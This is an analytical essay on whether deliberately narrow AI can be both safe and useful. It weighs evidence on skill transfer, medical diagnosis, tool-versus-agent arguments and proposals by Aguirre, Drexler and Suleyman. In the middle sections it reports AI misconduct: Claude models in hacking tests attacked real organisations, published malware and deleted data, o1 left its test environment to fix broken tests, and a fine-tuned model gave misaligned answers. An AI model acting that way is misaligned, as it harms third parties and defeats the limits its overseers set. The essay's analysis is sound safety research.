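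The familiar problem is that the models could already do a great deal before the experiment began, which can make the results misleading. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's answers to mathematics problems at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out habits the model already had. Other families of models gained little from random rewards. Some of the benefit from poker may also have come from bringing out existing habits.

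A better test starts with an untrained network. Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained small networks only on the output of very simple computer rules, each of which turns one row of black and white cells into the next. They then reused the networks to predict chess moves and solve simple reasoning puzzles. Networks trained on complex patterns did better than those trained on repetitive or nearly random ones. This suggests that some of what a network learns is useful for unrelated tasks, which supports step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument a little, but it is far from showing that a chess network could run a company.

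I suspect that language models transfer skills between tasks more than people do partly because all their tasks take a similar form. They answer both poker and algebra questions by writing out steps, a shared element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, so a better way of writing out steps helps with both.

### Narrow training, broad change

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

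The model seems to have learned more about character than about code. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had no such effect. A team at OpenAI later found internal features in an affected model that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening these features made the misbehaviour more common, and weakening them made it less common. A few hundred good examples were enough to undo the misbehaviour.

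A tendency spread because the model had already learned from its training text what malicious characters are like, but none of this made the model better at planning. AlphaFold has no such characters to draw on. The experiment is therefore evidence that giving a general model a narrow job doesn't make it narrow, and it weakens Drexler's later suggestion that general models can safely fill narrow roles after some further training. It provides very little evidence about specialised systems that developers train from scratch.

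### Diagnosis

Medicine allows a more direct comparison, because specialised and general models have taken the same tests. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no medical tuning, using only careful prompting. Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were made from. The medical versions did better in only 12% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38%, and tied in the rest.

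Exam questions supply all the relevant facts, so they don't test planning. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested it using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with only a short description, and the doctor or program had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Each test had a price. Twenty-one experienced doctors got 20% of cases right on average. OpenAI's o3, a general model, got almost 79% right but ordered many expensive tests.

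The researchers then had o3 play several doctors, including one who keeps a list of possible diagnoses, one who chooses tests and one who watches the cost. Accuracy stayed at about 80% while the cost fell by around 70%, to less than the doctors had spent. As with DeepMind's agents, a general model with a little specialised organisation did best.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, and the cases came from every specialty, while most doctors know one field well and refer other patients elsewhere. Earlier studies found low correlations between cases, which suggests that the range of specialties would hurt the doctors considerably. A language model that has read about every disease doesn't have that problem. Its advantage could come mostly from broad knowledge, with reasoning adding less than the scores suggest.

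The best clinical evidence on AI for reading medical images still concerns specialised programs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used a program made for breast scans found 29% more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The program only gives each scan a risk score, so, like AlphaFold, it does not need to plan.

### Leading is not the same as being necessary

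General systems now lead in research mathematics and in diagnosis from written cases. This lead does not prove that these tasks require generality, because it could have other explanations.

The simplest advantage of general models is financial. A company can sell one to programmers, lawyers and students, so it can afford far more training than anyone would pay for in a program that only proves theorems. General models also take problems in ordinary language, while AlphaProof needed people to translate them into a formal language. Training on nearly all written text also covers nearly all written mathematics. A specialised model might need that breadth within its subject but nothing outside it.

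Some tasks don't require generality, since AlphaFold, AlphaGeometry and Stockfish do them without it. We don't know whether research mathematics requires it. No specialised prover has matched the results of 2026, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say he would expect this if the hardest proofs depend on patterns that work everywhere.

One test would be to train a model only on mathematics, with as much computing power as a frontier model gets, and give it the same 4,000 problems. If it solved about as many, that would be strong evidence against (b) for mathematics. If it solved hardly any, researchers would need to check whether it lacked general planning ability or just the ability to read a badly written paper. A cheaper test would be to train an existing model to lose its skills outside mathematics and count how many proofs it could still find. The result would be harder to interpret, because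 the training might accidentally damage the model's mathematical ability too. Training a mathematics-only model would cost about as much as training a new general model, but it would have far fewer customers, which may be why no company has announced plans to do it.

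## What the evidence means for proposals to keep AI limited

Several people want governments or companies to favour limited AI even if the market favours general models. Limited AI here means systems that their makers deliberately restrict in domain, actions or goals.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre rates AI systems on three properties: autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they cover) and intelligence (how well they do them). A bot that bids in auctions has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has great skill in one narrow field. Aguirre wants to stop developers from building systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow most other systems, with more care for those that combine two.

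### Four claims behind "safe and useful"

The case for limited AI is that it would be both safe and useful. For that to be true of narrow systems, four claims have to hold:

1. Narrow superhuman systems are possible.
2. They can do the tasks that people most want done.
3. They stay limited when people combine them or give them tools.
4. They are safe.

Stockfish is enough to prove that narrow superhuman systems are possible, and Yudkowsky never denied it.

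It is less clear whether narrow systems can do the most valuable tasks. AlphaFold and the breast-screening program do useful work, but general models now lead in research mathematics and in diagnosis from written cases. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler, on Slate Star Codex, raises the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which they may have only because they know a little about thousands of subjects. According to the review, Drexler agrees that such tasks need reasoning across many domains, but thinks a system could provide it as a service without being an agent. He may be right, but that system would no longer be narrow, because his proposal restricts its goals rather than its domain.

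A better answer is that people can supply the general planning, so limited systems don't have to do whole tasks. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, points out that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, since human nuclear physicists could work with better tools. It concedes that cures for diseases would take longer this way, and calls this a real drawback.

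Most of the research on human experts has little bearing on the last two claims. Whether chess masters win by recognising patterns or by looking ahead doesn't matter to any of the four, because an engine that searches is as confined to chess as a network that doesn't. Studies of chess lessons and memory training show that narrow training rarely improves people's other abilities, but language models may learn differently. The theorem about world models is more relevant to the third claim. If developers keep adding goals that take many steps, the system has to learn to predict more of its environment, so they can't widen its uses indefinitely and keep its knowledge narrow.

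### A narrow assignment is not a narrow system

A developer can get a machine that does one job by building a system with no other abilities, or by telling a general system to do only that job. The two may look identical while everything goes well, but if something unexpected happens, the general system can use abilities unrelated to the job.

This happened to Anthropic in tests of its models' hacking ability. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Each test was a bounded exercise in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

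Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as the fictional one, copied its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, but found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything.

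The models attacked real organisations even though claim (c), that the system pursues goals of its own in the wider world, was apparently false. A bounded goal limits what a system tries to achieve, but not the actions it may take to achieve it.

None of the assignments stated which systems were off limits, which may partly explain what the models did. When the investigators reran part of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 usually continued even after they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

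These incidents are evidence against relying on narrow assignments to limit a general model, but not against using narrow systems. Stockfish would go on printing chess moves even if someone accidentally connected it to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, which suggests that restricting a general model's actions works better than restricting its goal. Such behaviour was rare, as the first three incidents came from about 141,000 test runs in which a model could have got online, but companies run their models so often that even very rare failures will sometimes happen.

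### Why tools might turn into agents

The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky called an AI system that only gives advice a "tool" and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that waiting for people takes time. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software becomes.

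People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of a human and a program, the human once helped a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that choosing what to learn makes a system more intelligent. A network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and will improve faster if it can select them. Gwern cites a result for a simple problem in which reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples if they arrive at random, but only log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. For example, if a glue melts at some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, finding that temperature to within a tenth of a degree takes roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but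 about ten if each test is at the middle of the remaining range.

Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act.

The argument about learning is sound, but much of what Gwern counts as action is very mild, such as a network choosing which part of a picture to examine more closely. AlphaGo, one of the essay's own examples, reached professional level by predicting moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games didn't contain. It helped to generate its own training data, but it can still only play Go. So the argument gives good reason to expect choices within a task, but little reason to expect general planning or goals in the wider world.

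Gwern would answer that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings, so a program that controls more of its surroundings can do more. This is a serious point in fields like medicine, where the most informative data often come from new experiments. A medical system that chose its own data would be making decisions about laboratories and patients.

The post *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. When someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan should make good use of the available resources, including the AI, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. This could happen only with a tool that plans broadly enough to include itself among the options, which a route finder can't do.

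Drexler accepts part of the economic argument. In missile defence and fast trading, he expects competition to push people into giving AI control of individual decisions. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategy, where quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose, by instinct if time is short. Strategies can also include fast responses that people have approved in advance. The United States, for example, took decades to plan and revise its nuclear strategy, but that strategy allows for a very quick counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior leaders to keep their authority, unless more powerful people remove them.

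This is a good reason to doubt that competition will force leaders to hand over strategy, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay in control in any useful sense. A leader who can't judge the options has little influence beyond choosing among them, and Drexler himself warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. Leaders can also hand over strategy by delegating many small decisions. A retailer that lets AI set every price, order and work schedule has automated much of its strategy, even if the board still votes on a plan each year.

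Developers have been building agents, which *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes to customer demand. It also argues that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix some broken tests. But o1 is a general language model. Stockfish, a narrow system, has become far stronger over the years and still only plays chess.

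### Can narrow parts add up to a general planner?

Suppose a shop connects three programs. One lists possible prices for a product, another forecasts the sales at each price, and a third calculates the profit. A few lines of code then select the most profitable price. The combined system plans because it compares the predicted profits at several prices, even though none of the three programs plans on its own.

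This planner is still narrow because it can only set prices. The owner could replace the first program with one that can propose anything from hiring staff to suing a competitor, and the second with one that can predict how employees, judges and customers will react. The code that connects them would hardly change, but the combination would have something close to general planning ability.

Combining systems that don't plan can easily produce one that does, but how general the combined system is depends on which domains its parts cover. Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with search, and it plans only in chess because both parts deal only with chess.

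Drexler's proposal depends on combining AI services, and he admits that the combinations could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He writes that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and calls for research on how to design stable, transparent combinations and on what agent-like behaviour would look like. He also thinks people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and says this would be particularly difficult to deal with.

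Some have worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers are unlikely to treat cancer research as one task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and analyse data, while ethics rules and regulators would still require human oversight of trials. Dividing the work does make kidnapping less likely, because it would not help a program model cells. But Drexler also expects AI to take over project management and help decide where the money goes. Those services would need to compare very different courses of action, so they would do most of the general planning.

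Aguirre's plan also relies on combining systems. According to Keep The Future Human, none of the parts would come close to human-level general intelligence, and only the composite system would be both highly general and highly capable. Soares's objection that general intelligence would return somewhere in such a collection applies to Aguirre's plan as well as Drexler's. People would monitor how the parts worked together, which may be easier when the parts exchange messages people can read, but the essay acknowledges that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways that people find harder to follow.

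Researchers could measure how quickly general planning ability arises as they combine narrow systems. They could connect several systems for one job, such as designing a drug, and then give the combination goals it wasn't built for. If it achieved more of these goals as they added systems, even though no single system improved, that would be evidence that it was becoming a general planner.

The same question arises in a simpler form with tools. A language model connected to a chess engine, a bank account and a laboratory can use all three for a single purpose, while a protein predictor with the same connections could use none of them. The third claim is therefore fairly safe for a single narrow system, doubtful for a broad collection of such systems, and false for general models, which become more capable with each tool.

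### Harm without a plan

A system that never plans can still do harm. The chapter on tools compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to illustrate that a tool is neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe.

Misuse is the most obvious danger, and keeping a system narrow helps only if its one skill isn't dangerous. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to break the law. An AI with the same knowledge might help without being persuaded. Developers can train it to refuse, but if they release it for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards. Drexler has similar concerns about criminals, and about systems that give people what they want in ways that harm them, such as addictive games.

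Tools can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Gwern calls a tool potentially "very unsafe" outside routine use, because the people who supply its training examples avoid the worst mistakes. A program that learned to drive only from careful drivers might never see a skid, and so might not learn to recover from one. The Go programs that lost to a simple trick show that even superhuman skill can have such gaps. More planning might have helped in some of these cases, so limiting a system's ability to plan can make it safer in one respect and less safe in another.

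A tool can do harm even when it works as intended. A navigation app may find the fastest route for each driver, but if thousands of drivers follow its advice, they can clog side streets and slow everyone down. Nobody has misused the app, and it has no goals. People in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused navigation apps of causing this kind of trouble.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Aguirre proposes the most detailed set of rules. Governments would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, and enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips, which only a few companies make. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability and face lighter regulation.

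A cap on computation that stopped the largest general models would hardly affect narrow systems like AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

In a footnote, Aguirre raises the main objection to his own plan, which is that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. It may therefore be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to plan badly or to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make them less useful for research and design. AlphaFold shows that the properties don't always rise together, so the objection applies mainly to general tools. Aguirre would also require autonomous systems to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proofs can already provide such guarantees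 for simple properties of short programs, but not yet for large AI systems.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced that Microsoft AI, which he leads, would develop superhuman systems for particular domains and restrict their autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors solved up to 85% of its test cases. But the panel is a general language model given a narrow task, so its success doesn't show that a specialised medical superintelligence is possible. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, work and feel supported, which seems hard to confine to one domain.

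Suleyman himself raises the objection that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts limits could fall behind one that doesn't. He says addressing this will take coordination between companies and governments, but doesn't propose a particular agreement.

In 2025 the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project published a scenario in which society gets many of the benefits of advanced AI from controllable tools with limited agency. Nearly all the experts interviewed for it preferred this future, at least in the near term. But the organisers chose whom to interview, and they later said that people saw tools mostly as an interim solution that would leave time to prepare for more general AI. In a commenter's survey of one online forum, only one in 39 users supported banning AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban. A temporary preference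 for tools would do little to counter the pressures that Gwern describes unless somebody enforced it.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) say they think too much AI research tries to replace human workers, and they want more of it to help people and AI models work well together. They blame the imbalance partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. The incentives are the main obstacle, since a company that can automate a job completely saves the whole salary. The proposal is compatible with very general AI, because a model that helps a chemist at every step may know as much, and plan as well, as one that replaces her.
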